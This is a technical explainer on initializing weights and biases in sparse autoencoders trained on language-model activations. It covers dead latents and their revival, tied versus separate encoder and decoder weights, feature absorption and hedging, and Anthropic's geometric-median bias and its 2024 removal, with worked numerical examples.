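# Weight initialization and bias handling in sparse autoencoders

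## What a sparse autoencoder is and what must be set before training

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, to break each activation vector into a few parts that a person may be able to name. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of the larger network computes for one piece of input, such as a token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a language model. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model used in many of these experiments, the list has 768 entries. The entries are hard to interpret individually. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

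The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This can work because each input contains only a few of the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It learns many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, and reconstructs each vector from a small number of them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned units "latents" and reserves "feature" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent, because the two may not coincide. Every weight and bias needs an initial value before training, and for some latents those values never change.

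### The equations

Let x be an activation vector with d entries, and let the autoencoder have n latents, with n usually several times d or more. The form with a shared pre-encoder bias is

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector z holds one number per latent, most of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc, written w_i, is the direction latent i detects. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec, written v_i, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and the n columns together make up the dictionary. The shared bias b has d entries; the autoencoder subtracts it from the input and adds it back after decoding. The encoder bias b_enc has one entry per latent. The pre-activation of latent i, a_i = w_i·(x − b) + b_enc,i, is the input to σ.

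The form with separate biases subtracts nothing from the input:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Both forms can express the same functions, because −W_enc b can go into the encoder bias, but they need not train alike.

The function σ is what makes z sparse. The earliest of the standard choices, in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, is ReLU, which replaces negative pre-activations by zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU by itself leaves far too many latents active, so the training loss carries an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient λ:

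L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The penalty shrinks every activation, including those that should be large. Training can also lower the penalty just by rescaling the weights. Halving the encoder weights and biases while doubling the decoder columns halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each decoder column at length 1. The April recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

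TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Choosing k therefore sets the number of active latents directly, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied TopK to language-model activations at large scale, with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

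JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ, passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it is above θ, and outputs zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with a latent whose pre-activation is small but sometimes positive when its feature is absent. ReLU lets those small positive values through. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount. A threshold removes them without shrinking the activations above it. The paper's sparsity penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations.

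### Four starting choices, and the plain random start

Before training, someone has to fix four things:

1. the directions and lengths of the decoder columns;
2. the encoder weights;
3. the decoder bias, which is b in the shared form and b_dec in the separate one;
4. the encoder bias.

(JumpReLU adds the threshold, which Lieberum and colleagues start at 0.001 for every latent.)

A simple way to initialize a sparse autoencoder is to draw the weights at random and set the biases to zero. Bricken and colleagues drew the weights with Kaiming uniform initialization, the default in the programming library PyTorch, but computed the decoder bias from the data. Kaiming uniform initialization draws each entry independently from a uniform range around zero, which narrows as the number of inputs to the layer grows so that the outputs stay at a reasonable scale. Others draw the entries from a Gaussian.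 The choice hardly matters for the decoder once each column has been rescaled to a fixed length, because rescaling a column preserves only its direction. For the encoder, the width of the distribution still sets how large the first activations are.

That fixed length is 1 in most recipes. In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic uses lengths from 0.05 to 1, chosen "in an unprincipled way", and considers 0.1 reasonable in most cases. It also notes that the initial reconstruction loss rises with the number of latents, and suggests this could become a problem in very wide autoencoders.

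Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 1/√768, or 0.04. With zero biases, a random encoder row has an even chance of giving a positive pre-activation on any given input, so under ReLU roughly half of all latents fire on each input at the first step, and training has to reduce that number. If the encoder and decoder are drawn separately, the direction a latent detects is unrelated to the direction it writes. Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose removes this mismatch.

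### What the experiments measure

A dead latent is one that never activates over a stated number of inputs, which varies a lot between studies. Gao and colleagues and Anthropic's April 2024 update both use 10 million tokens or samples. Bricken and colleagues checked the previous 12,500 training steps, which at their batch size of 8,192 is about 102 million activation vectors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses 1 million samples. A latent that fires once in 30 million tokens would usually count as dead by Gao and colleagues' definition and alive by Bricken and colleagues', so death rates from different studies are not directly comparable. A latent can also be alive without being useful. Bricken and colleagues found a large cluster of latents that fired about once in 10 million tokens and almost never had a recognizable meaning.

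L0, the average number of active latents per input, can be unstable. Anthropic's team reports cases where training twice as long with half the latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by under 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

Normalized reconstruction error is the autoencoder's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error from always predicting the average activation vector. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than that constant prediction. Some papers call it the fraction of variance unexplained.

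The last measure is the rise in language-model loss. Researchers run the language model with x̂ substituted for x and record how much worse it predicts the next token. This measure can disagree with reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues found that normalized error was roughly equal across the places in the model where they trained autoencoders, but the rise in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers. Many papers convert the rise into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% is the result of deleting the activations. Gao and colleagues distrust this percentage, with reason. Their largest autoencoder scores 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted predicts only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

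### Why a silent latent stays as it started

Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it would alter the loss. Write e = x − x̂ for the error on one input and take the loss ‖e‖². For latent i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v_i = −2 z_i e

∂L/∂w_i = −2 (e·v_i) σ′(a_i) (x − b)

∂L/∂b_enc,i = −2 (e·v_i) σ′(a_i)

where σ′(a_i) is the slope of the activation function at the latent's pre-activation. Suppose the latent does not fire on this input. Then z_i is zero, and the decoder gradient vanishes. The activation function is also flat there, because nudging a pre-activation that ReLU or TopK has already zeroed leaves it zeroed, so σ′(a_i) is zero and both encoder gradients vanish. An L1 penalty changes nothing, since its gradient passes through the same slope.

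On one input this is harmless and even desirable: a latent for Korean text should not learn from English. But a dead latent is silent on every input, and a sum of zeros over the whole dataset is still zero. Its encoder row, decoder column and encoder bias all stop moving. (Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients, so a latent that has only just fallen silent drifts a little further before it stops.)

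JumpReLU largely follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives its slope as 1 above the threshold and 0 below. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add an approximate gradient for the threshold itself, but only when the pre-activation is within a narrow window around it, 0.001 wide in their experiments.

A dead latent can still revive if other parameters change. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two cases. A latent whose pre-activations are positive but never in the top k can revive when those of the selected latents shrink. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input can revive only if the shared bias b shifts. With separate biases, this second kind of latent cannot revive, because its pre-activation is w_i·x + b_enc,i, where w_i and b_enc,i are frozen and the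 data x is fixed.

Latents also die during training. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) hypothesizes that latents in the nearly silent cluster never learned a useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushed their activations down whenever they fired. A poor initialization could kill a latent this way even if it fires at first.

### A forward pass by hand

This example uses two input dimensions, three latents, ReLU and no L1 penalty. It sets x = (3, 1), b = (1, 0) and b_enc = 0, so x − b = (2, 1). The encoder and decoder directions below all have length 1, and the encoder is not the decoder's transpose.

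| Latent | w_i | v_i | Pre-activation | z_i | Gradient on w_i | Gradient on v_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 2 | (−0.8, −0.4) | (0.8, −2.4) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 1 | (2.4, 1.2) | (0.4, −1.2) |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is x̂ = 2(0.8, 0.6) + 1(0.6, −0.8) + (1, 0) = (3.2, 0.4). The error is e = (−0.2, 0.6), with squared length 0.40.

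Latent 3 writes in the direction (0, 1), where most of the error lies. If it had fired with strength 0.6, the squared error would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.04. But it gets no gradient, because its encoder row points away from the input. If every input in the dataset has a first entry above 1 and a second entry above 0, latent 3 never fires, and its weights keep their random initial values.

The shared bias b does move. Its gradient on this input is (0.8, −2.4), so one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 takes it to (0.92, 0.24). That raises latent 3's pre-activation slightly, from −2 to −1.856, as a side effect of reducing the error left by the other two latents.

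### Repairing dead latents

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling, which in effect initialized them a second time, from data. At four points in training, they gave each dead latent a new decoder column and encoder row, both pointing along an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

The main method now for reviving dead latents is AuxK, an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues. The training code flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. For each input, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and decodes only those into a vector ê. It then adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a weight of about 1/32, where e is the error left by the live latents' reconstruction. The added term gives the dead latents a gradient, which trains them to reconstruct that error. AuxK adds about 10% to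 the training compute.

The AuxK loss often works very well. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, it cut dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% in an autoencoder with 9,216 latents and k = 64, though the uncertainty on the second figure, from three seeds, is larger than the figure itself. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) removed the loss from standard autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-8B and found 61% to 83% of latents dead, depending on the layer. In the paper's main runs, which kept the loss, at least 99% were alive. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe is an exception to the paper's claim that all the major public recipes its authors know of include such a loss or an equivalent, since it used no revival method and still ended with under 1% dead. The removal experiment also suggests that AuxK can hide differences between starting weights, because a good start and a bad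 one may finish with the same number of dead latents when it is on.

AuxK's auxiliary path applies its own ReLU, so, as Simon and colleagues point out, a dead latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient from this loss either. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through. In a synthetic check, these latents then received nonzero gradients, but the check does not show whether they go on to learn anything useful.

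Latent 3 in the example falls into this gap because its pre-activation is −2. Standard AuxK would skip it, as the main loss does, no matter how well its decoder column matched the error.

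## Tied or separate encoder and decoder weights

Latent 3 does not fire because it detects one direction and writes another. Tied weights prevent this mismatch because the encoder is the decoder's transpose throughout training, so w_i and v_i are the same vector for every latent. If latent 3 detected its own decoder column, (0, 1), its pre-activation on that input would be 1 instead of −2, and it would fire.

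Tying the weights does not revive a latent that is already dead. The gradient of the shared weights is the sum of the encoder and decoder gradients, and both are zero when the latent never activates. A tied latent that points away from every input therefore keeps its initial direction, as an untied one would.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the encoder and decoder weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper on sparse autoencoders for language models. In another early paper, published within weeks of it, Bricken and colleagues trained the two sets of weights separately.

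### The case for tying

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very close to, the direction that defines it. Tying the encoder and decoder weights makes the two directions identical, so researchers don't have to choose which one to interpret. Tying also halves the memory needed for the weights. Bricken and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Tying would reduce that to about 10 billion.

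*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), a LessWrong post by a member of Cunningham's team, compares the two methods. The discussion under it includes further arguments for tying. One is that a tied autoencoder is easier to explain, because if the input lies far along a direction, the reconstruction adds that same direction back.

Tying also affects ablation, an experiment that removes one latent's contribution to see what depends on it. Suppose a latent has zero bias and a direction X of length 1, and fires with strength 5. If its weights are tied, subtracting 5X from the activation vector reduces the latent exactly to zero, and the rest of the reconstruction changes only through interference with other latents. If its weights are separate and it detects X but writes Y, the same subtraction removes 5X from the input but 5Y from the reconstruction, which leaves an unwanted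 difference of 5X − 5Y.

The last argument is that tied weights are, in principle, expressive enough to reconstruct the input. If the encoder matrix is W, the decoder matrix is Wᵀ. Without the biases and the ReLU, the autoencoder computes WᵀWx, which equals x whenever WᵀW is the identity matrix. Many matrices satisfy this condition.

I think this last argument proves little.

The ReLU makes the code sparse, so leaving it out removes the hard part of the problem. WᵀW describes the reconstruction when all latents contribute at once. The interference between one latent and another is an entry of WWᵀ, an n × n matrix with rank at most d. When there are more latents than dimensions (n > d), WWᵀ cannot be the identity, so some latents must respond to each other's directions.

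Aidan Ewart, one of the paper's authors, was not fully convinced by tying either. He pointed out in the same discussion that separate weights let a latent subtract its match with direction B from its match with direction A, which could remove noise if A and B never occur together but are not orthogonal.

### Crosstalk between similar latents

Bricken and colleagues make essentially this argument for separate weights. Their autoencoder learned three latents for different kinds of base64 string, a way of writing binary data as text. The three latents had similar decoder columns. Their encoder rows were also similar but had larger angles between them, which reduced crosstalk, the response of one latent to another latent's feature.

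A two-dimensional example shows why the tilt helps. Let the decoder columns be v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The input contains only the first feature at strength 1, so x = (1, 0), and the shared bias is zero. The right answer is z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0.

| Encoder | Encoder bias | z_1 | z_2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
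| Tied | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| Tied | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Separate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With zero bias, the tied encoder activates latent 2 at 0.8 even though its feature is absent. A bias of −0.4 gives a decent reconstruction, but both latents still fire. A bias of −0.8 turns off latent 2 but reduces latent 1 to a fifth of its correct activation. No single bias shared by the two latents can turn off latent 2 and keep latent 1 at its correct activation.

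Separate weights allow the encoder rows w_1 = (1, −4/3) and w_2 = (0, 5/3). Each row has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder column and 0 with the other, so the autoencoder recovers both features exactly, whether they occur alone or together.

A JumpReLU threshold between 0.8 and 1 would also fix this particular input. But if the first feature appears at strength 1.25, latent 2's tied pre-activation rises to 1. The second feature would produce the same value at strength 1, so a threshold on latent 2 cannot separate the two cases.

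The tilt gives both new rows a length of 5/3, so they amplify random noise in the input by two thirds compared with a row of length 1. They also point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. The base64 rows were still similar to each other, so training there seems to have stopped well short of full cancellation.

The example also shows that clean ablation requires w_1·v_1 to be 1 but doesn't require the two vectors to be equal. Latent 1's encoder and decoder directions are now quite different, but their dot product is still 1, so subtracting the latent's contribution along the decoder column takes it exactly to zero.

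### How good the 2023 evidence was

Neither team ran a thorough comparison. Bricken and colleagues say they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations because they introduced their changes at different times and the changes can interact. The architectures also differed in their biases. Cunningham's had no decoder bias, while Bricken's used the same one for both input and output.

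The two teams also studied different parts of the network. Anthropic's autoencoders reconstructed the activations of an MLP layer, the part of each transformer block that applies a nonlinear function to its neurons. Cunningham and colleagues report that tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations. Their MLP dictionaries had many dead latents. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for automated interpretation, and separate matrices kept more of them active. Both teams preferred separate weights in MLP layers, so they disagreed less than their choices suggest.

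In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and separate encoder and decoder weights on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. He measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and decoder column. The median was 0.5, with a large cluster of latents around that value and a smaller one near 0.75.

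Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the encoder and decoder directions are clearly aligned to some extent. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, far from the 0 degrees of tied weights. In the two-latent example the cosine is 0.6. Nanda and Anthropic both interpret the gap to mean that the decoder column approximates the feature's true direction, while the encoder row is the best direction for detecting it amid interference.

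Nanda's median excludes the latents that fired on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens, about 60% of the total. The encoder rows of these latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, while their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. Tied weights could not produce that pattern, but it is hardly an advantage of separate weights, because these latents contributed very little to the reconstruction. Nanda also reports a bug that let the lengths of the decoder columns drift. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, but the bug may have affected training.

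The measurement shows that when the weights are untied, the encoder rows move away from the decoder columns during training. This does not show that the result is better, because the rows could have moved to reduce crosstalk or for some less desirable reason.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is a less welcome reason for a latent's encoder and decoder weights to differ. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder that seemed to fire on words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fired instead, and its decoder column contained some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the direction.

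In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire when a more specific one does, and the specific latent supplies its contribution instead. Examining only the inputs where the general latent fires would not reveal this gap. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Absorption is often partial, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes many cases where the general latent still fires weakly.

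The absorption paper includes a proof that sparsity rewards this. Take two orthogonal directions of length 1, g for a general feature and s for a specific one that occurs only when g does. Let δ, between 0 and 1, set the degree of absorption:

w_1 = g − δs, v_1 = g

w_2 = s, v_2 = s + δg

If the input is the general feature g alone, latent 1 fires at 1 and latent 2 does not fire. If the input also contains the specific feature s, latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases for any δ. But the L1 penalty on g + s is proportional to 2 − δ, so it falls as δ, the degree of absorption, increases. At δ = 1, latent 1 does not fire when s is present.

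(The second decoder column is longer than 1 here. Fixing its length at 1 makes latent 2 fire at √2 under full absorption, so the total falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption still pays.)

TopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption lets the autoencoder represent two features with one latent and use the spare latent for something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy autoencoder with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch.

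In this construction, each latent's encoder row must differ from its decoder column. Tying the weights sets w_1 equal to v_1, which forces δ to be 0 and rules out this form of absorption.

### Tying in the toy experiments

Chanin and co-authors tested this in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million activation vectors generated from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1.

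When the four features fired independently, separate weights recovered all of them. Absorption appeared when one of the rarer features fired only alongside the common one, at the same overall rate as before. The common feature's latent then fired at 0.99 when that feature occurred alone and at 0 when both occurred, while the rarer feature's latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly the √2 that full absorption predicts. Absorption became partial when the common feature's strength varied slightly. Its latent then fired at 1.14 when the feature occurred alone and at 0.20 when both features had strength 1.

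Tying the weights removed the absorption, and the encoder and decoder both learned the true directions.

The second test added superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions and cosine similarities of about ±0.1 between features. Separate weights again produced absorption. Tied weights again recovered every direction, but this time the reconstruction error was not zero. Crosstalk would explain some of that error, because tied rows respond to every overlapping feature. But the L1 coefficient was also 1,000 times larger than in the first test, and a larger penalty creates error by itself by shrinking activations, so the test does not show how much of the error came from tying.

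Even without superposition, tying the weights does not guarantee that the autoencoder learns the correct features. Two tied latents along (g − s)/√2 and (g + s)/√2 also reconstruct both g and g + s perfectly, and the first does not activate when s is present. Their activations add up to 1.41 on either input, compared with 1 and 2 for the correct pair. The incorrect pair therefore has a lower average penalty if the specific feature is present in more than about 41% of the general feature's occurrences. In the toy experiment it was present in 20% of them, which favours the correct pair.

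### Whether the toy result carries over

The toy post did not test tied weights on a real language model and said to expect higher reconstruction error there. It suggested a softer version, a loss term that keeps the encoder and decoder similar without making them equal. A commenter objected, without giving data, that tied weights give much less sparsity on real problems. The reply, also without data, was that sparsity gained through absorption is not worth having because absorption makes the latents harder to interpret.

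*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) later identified a problem that tying cannot fix. An autoencoder with too few latents for the features in the data mixes correlated features into one latent, because reconstructing several features badly can give a lower error than reconstructing one well. Unlike absorption, which makes the encoder and decoder differ, this hedging affects both in the same way.

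The paper shows this with a single tied latent. The input is g alone with probability 0.3 and g + s with probability 0.1. If the latent points exactly along g, it never reconstructs s, and the expected squared error is 0.1. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards s lowers the error to about 0.07, so the best tied latent is a mixture of g and s. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum.

Hedging also occurs in autoencoders trained on real language models. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder column should lose the part that a new latent now covers. They found such changes at every width they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the changes were much larger at 4,096 latents and below. Training would favor hedging in the same way if the weights were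 tied.

These experiments varied width, layer and sparsity but did not compare tied with separate weights, so they don't show whether tying would reduce absorption in a language model. The 2023 experiments on Pythia used tied weights on real activations, but they came before anyone had a measure of absorption. So far, the evidence that tying prevents absorption comes from toy data, and the reports that it reduces performance come from 2023 work on MLP layers.

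A compromise, which OpenAI tested in 2024, is to initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose and then train the two without tying them. This does not prevent absorption, because the L1 penalty falls as soon as δ moves away from 0 and so pushes the two matrices apart from the first training step.

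## Anthropic's 2023 shared bias at the geometric median, and its removal in 2024

Of the two early teams, only Bricken and colleagues used a shared pre-encoder bias b. They initialized it to the geometric median of the dataset, a central point that is much less sensitive to a few extreme activations than the mean is. Six months later, Anthropic stopped subtracting anything from the input and initialized the encoder and decoder biases to zero.

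Anthropic initialized the shared bias to the geometric median of the activations in 2023, as Gao and colleagues report. Simon and colleagues incorrectly write that it was the activation mean.

### Why Anthropic subtracted a bias

Bricken and colleagues treat each activation vector as a bias plus a weighted sum of feature directions. The bias is the same for every input, so the latents only have to reconstruct what varies.

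Anthropic trained its 2023 autoencoders on MLP activations taken after a ReLU, which are never negative, so every neuron that ever fires has a positive mean. Without a decoder bias, latents would have to reconstruct that constant offset and incur the L1 penalty for it on every input.

Anthropic based the shared bias on experiments with toy problems. When the synthetic data included a bias, their autoencoder failed to produce "bounce plots" until they added a learned bias to both the encoder input and the decoder output. They then constrained the two biases to be the same vector with opposite signs.

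The plots are probably like those in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Anthropic generated sparse vectors, projected them randomly into 32 dimensions, and fitted dictionaries of different sizes with a classical dictionary-learning method. It then plotted reconstruction error against the information needed to store the dictionary and its activations. The curves "bounced" at the correct dictionary size, where the trade-off between error and information was best. If an autoencoder produces no bounce, its plot lacks this sign of how many features the data contains.

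Bricken and colleagues say that observations by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, prompted their work on the bias. They don't say which observations, but Anthropic's May update highlights his finding that some models shift their data points to avoid the ReLU. In *more findings on memorization and double descent*, Hobbhahn trained small networks to memorize data and found that the first bias lifted the activations just above zero, where the ReLU would not remove them. This shift centres the activations away from the origin. He also reports that one toy model's results looked significantly different if its bias did not start at zero, though he does not show those results.

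Bricken and colleagues list the pre-encoder bias first among modifications ordered roughly by importance, ahead of untied weights and resampling, but give no measurements for it. The toy result concerns whether to have a bias at the input and output, and they do not report comparing the geometric median with the mean or with zero.

### The geometric median and how to compute it

The geometric median of N data points x_1, …, x_N is the point m that minimizes the sum of distances to them:

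m = argmin_b Σ_j ‖x_j − b‖

The mean instead minimizes the sum of squared distances. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the vectors x_j − m sum to zero at the mean, so a point 100 times as far away contributes a vector 100 times as long. At a geometric median that is not itself a data point, the unit vectors (x_j − m)/‖x_j − m‖ sum to zero, so each point's direction from m matters but its distance does not.

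In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a median of 3. Their distances to the median add up to 101, and their distances to the mean add up to 156. If the largest value were 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise to 202 and the median would still be 3.

The geometric median generally has no closed formula in higher dimensions. The standard way to approximate it is an iteration that the Hungarian mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts from a guess m_t, often the mean, and replaces it with a weighted average of the data in which each point's weight is the inverse of its distance from the guess:

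m_{t+1} = (Σ_j x_j / ‖x_j − m_t‖) / (Σ_j 1 / ‖x_j − m_t‖)

The formula comes from setting the gradient to zero. If the distances in the denominators are held at their current values, that condition is linear in m, and the formula is its solution. The new m changes the distances, so the calculation has to be repeated.

For the five values above, the first guess is 22. The value 100 is 78 away and gets a weight of 1/78, while the value 4 is 18 away and gets 1/18. The next guesses are 8.28, 4.17, 3.77 and 3.62, and later ones approach 3 slowly. A guess that lands on a data point would cause a division by zero, so code usually adds a tiny constant to the distances. Each iteration goes through all the data, so it makes sense to use a sample, as Gao and colleagues do.

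Bricken and colleagues do not explain why they preferred the geometric median to the mean. One possible reason is that latents can add their decoder columns but not subtract them. Suppose the data consists of a fixed offset and one feature that appears with strength 10 on 10% of inputs. The mean is then the offset plus 1 unit of the feature's direction. The geometric median is exactly the offset, because a point that holds more than half of the data is always its geometric median. Real activations usually contain several features at once, so no single point holds most of the data and the advantage is less clear.

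The choice matters least when the offset is very large. The distance between the mean μ and the geometric median m has a simple bound:

‖μ − m‖ ≤ average of ‖x − m‖ ≤ average of ‖x − μ‖ ≤ ‖σ‖

σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. The first step holds because the length of an average is at most the average length, the second because m minimizes the average distance, and the third because an average is never larger than the root mean square. So if the mean is 20 times as long as σ, subtracting the geometric median removes at least 95% of the mean's length. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default because it worked better than the mean on certain models.

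### The equivalence between shared and separate biases

Multiplying out the encoder's pre-activation shows that subtracting b is the same as changing the encoder bias:

W_enc(x − b) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b)

An autoencoder with a shared bias b therefore computes the same function as one with separate biases, b in the decoder and b_enc − W_enc b in the encoder. Adding W_enc b_dec to the encoder bias converts an autoencoder with separate biases to the shared form. Both forms have d + n bias parameters.

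Lieberum and colleagues use this equivalence in Gemma Scope. They train with a shared bias and then fold it into the encoder parameters, so users can feed activations into the finished autoencoder without subtracting the bias first. Folding in the bias doesn't change the pre-activations, so the thresholds stay the same.

In the shared form, setting b = μ and b_enc = 0 centres the input at initialization, where μ is the mean or another chosen centre. The separate form requires both b_dec = μ and b_enc = −W_enc μ, because setting the decoder bias alone does not centre the encoder's input.

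The earlier example with x = (3, 1) and b = (1, 0) shows the difference. Its three encoder rows were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), so −W_enc b is (−1, 0, 0.6).

| Starting biases | Pre-activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: b = (1, 0), b_enc = 0 | 2, 1, −2 | (3.2, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| Separate: b_dec = (1, 0), b_enc = (−1, 0, 0.6) | 2, 1, −2 | (3.2, 0.4) | 0.40 |
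| Separate: b_dec = (1, 0), b_enc = 0 | 3, 1, −2.6 | (4, 1) | 1.00 |

In the last row, the encoder receives the input with the offset included. Latents 1 and 2 happen to reconstruct x = (3, 1) by themselves, so the entire error comes from the decoder bias adding the offset a second time.

This also makes the 2023 toy result harder to interpret. If the toy autoencoders already had encoder and decoder biases, subtracting b from the input could only have changed where training started or how it proceeded, not what the autoencoders could represent. Bricken and colleagues do not say which biases the failing autoencoders had.

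### Why the two forms train differently

Two autoencoders that start with the same function can compute different functions after one training step. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to latent i's pre-activation. The gradient on encoder row i is g_i(x − b) in the shared form and g_i x in the separate form.

Suppose a step of plain gradient descent on input x, with learning rate η, changes the encoder row. On another input x′, this changes the latent's pre-activation by

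−η g_i (x − b)·(x′ − b) with a shared bias

−η g_i x·x′ with separate biases

Suppose the activation mean has length 10, b equals the mean, and x and x′ differ from it by vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions. Then (x − b)·(x′ − b) is about 0, while x·x′ is about 100. With separate biases, an adjustment to the encoder weights for one input changes the latent's response to every other input by almost as much. With a shared bias at the mean, the adjustment mainly affects inputs that differ from the mean in a similar way. Changes to the biases themselves have an additional effect. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so the numbers would be different, but the two forms would still differ.

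The bias gradients differ as well. A separate decoder bias has the gradient −2e, where e is the reconstruction error. A shared bias also changes the input, which adds a term for each active latent:

∂L/∂b = −2e + 2 Σ_i σ′(a_i)(e·v_i) w_i

In the example, the shared bias's gradient is (0.8, −2.4), twice the (0.4, −1.2) that a separate decoder bias would have. This doubling depends on the mismatch between the encoder and decoder.

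The added term can have the opposite effect if each encoder row equals its decoder column and the active columns are perpendicular and have length 1. It then cancels the part of the error that lies along the active columns. Moving b along one of those columns adds to the reconstruction but reduces the corresponding latent's activation by the same amount, so the output does not change. The gradient for the shared bias therefore comes only from the part of the error that the active latents cannot reconstruct. This makes the starting value of b more important, because the gradient pushes b less strongly toward the centre once active latents can reconstruct the offset.

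With separate biases, each encoder bias must learn its own correction, −w_i·μ, and can learn it only from inputs where its latent fires. The shared form needs only one vector, and any input that activates at least one latent can help train it.

### What Anthropic changed in April 2024

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses separate encoder and decoder biases, both initialized to zero. Anthropic doesn't explain why it stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input, and it reports no experiment that isolates this change. The team's goal was to lower the training loss, and it considers the new sparsity penalty the most important change. It also says that it has not tested every decision by removing or reversing it on its own.

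The team generally favours changes that consistently lower the loss by at least 1%, or that simplify training while leaving the loss about the same. Dropping the subtraction simplifies training, so it may have met the second standard, but Anthropic does not say so.

The recipe multiplies every activation vector by one constant so that the average length is √d. This doesn't mean-center the data, because it scales the mean and the spread by the same factor. A mean 10 times the spread stays 10 times the spread. Anthropic rescales so that a given sparsity coefficient means the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

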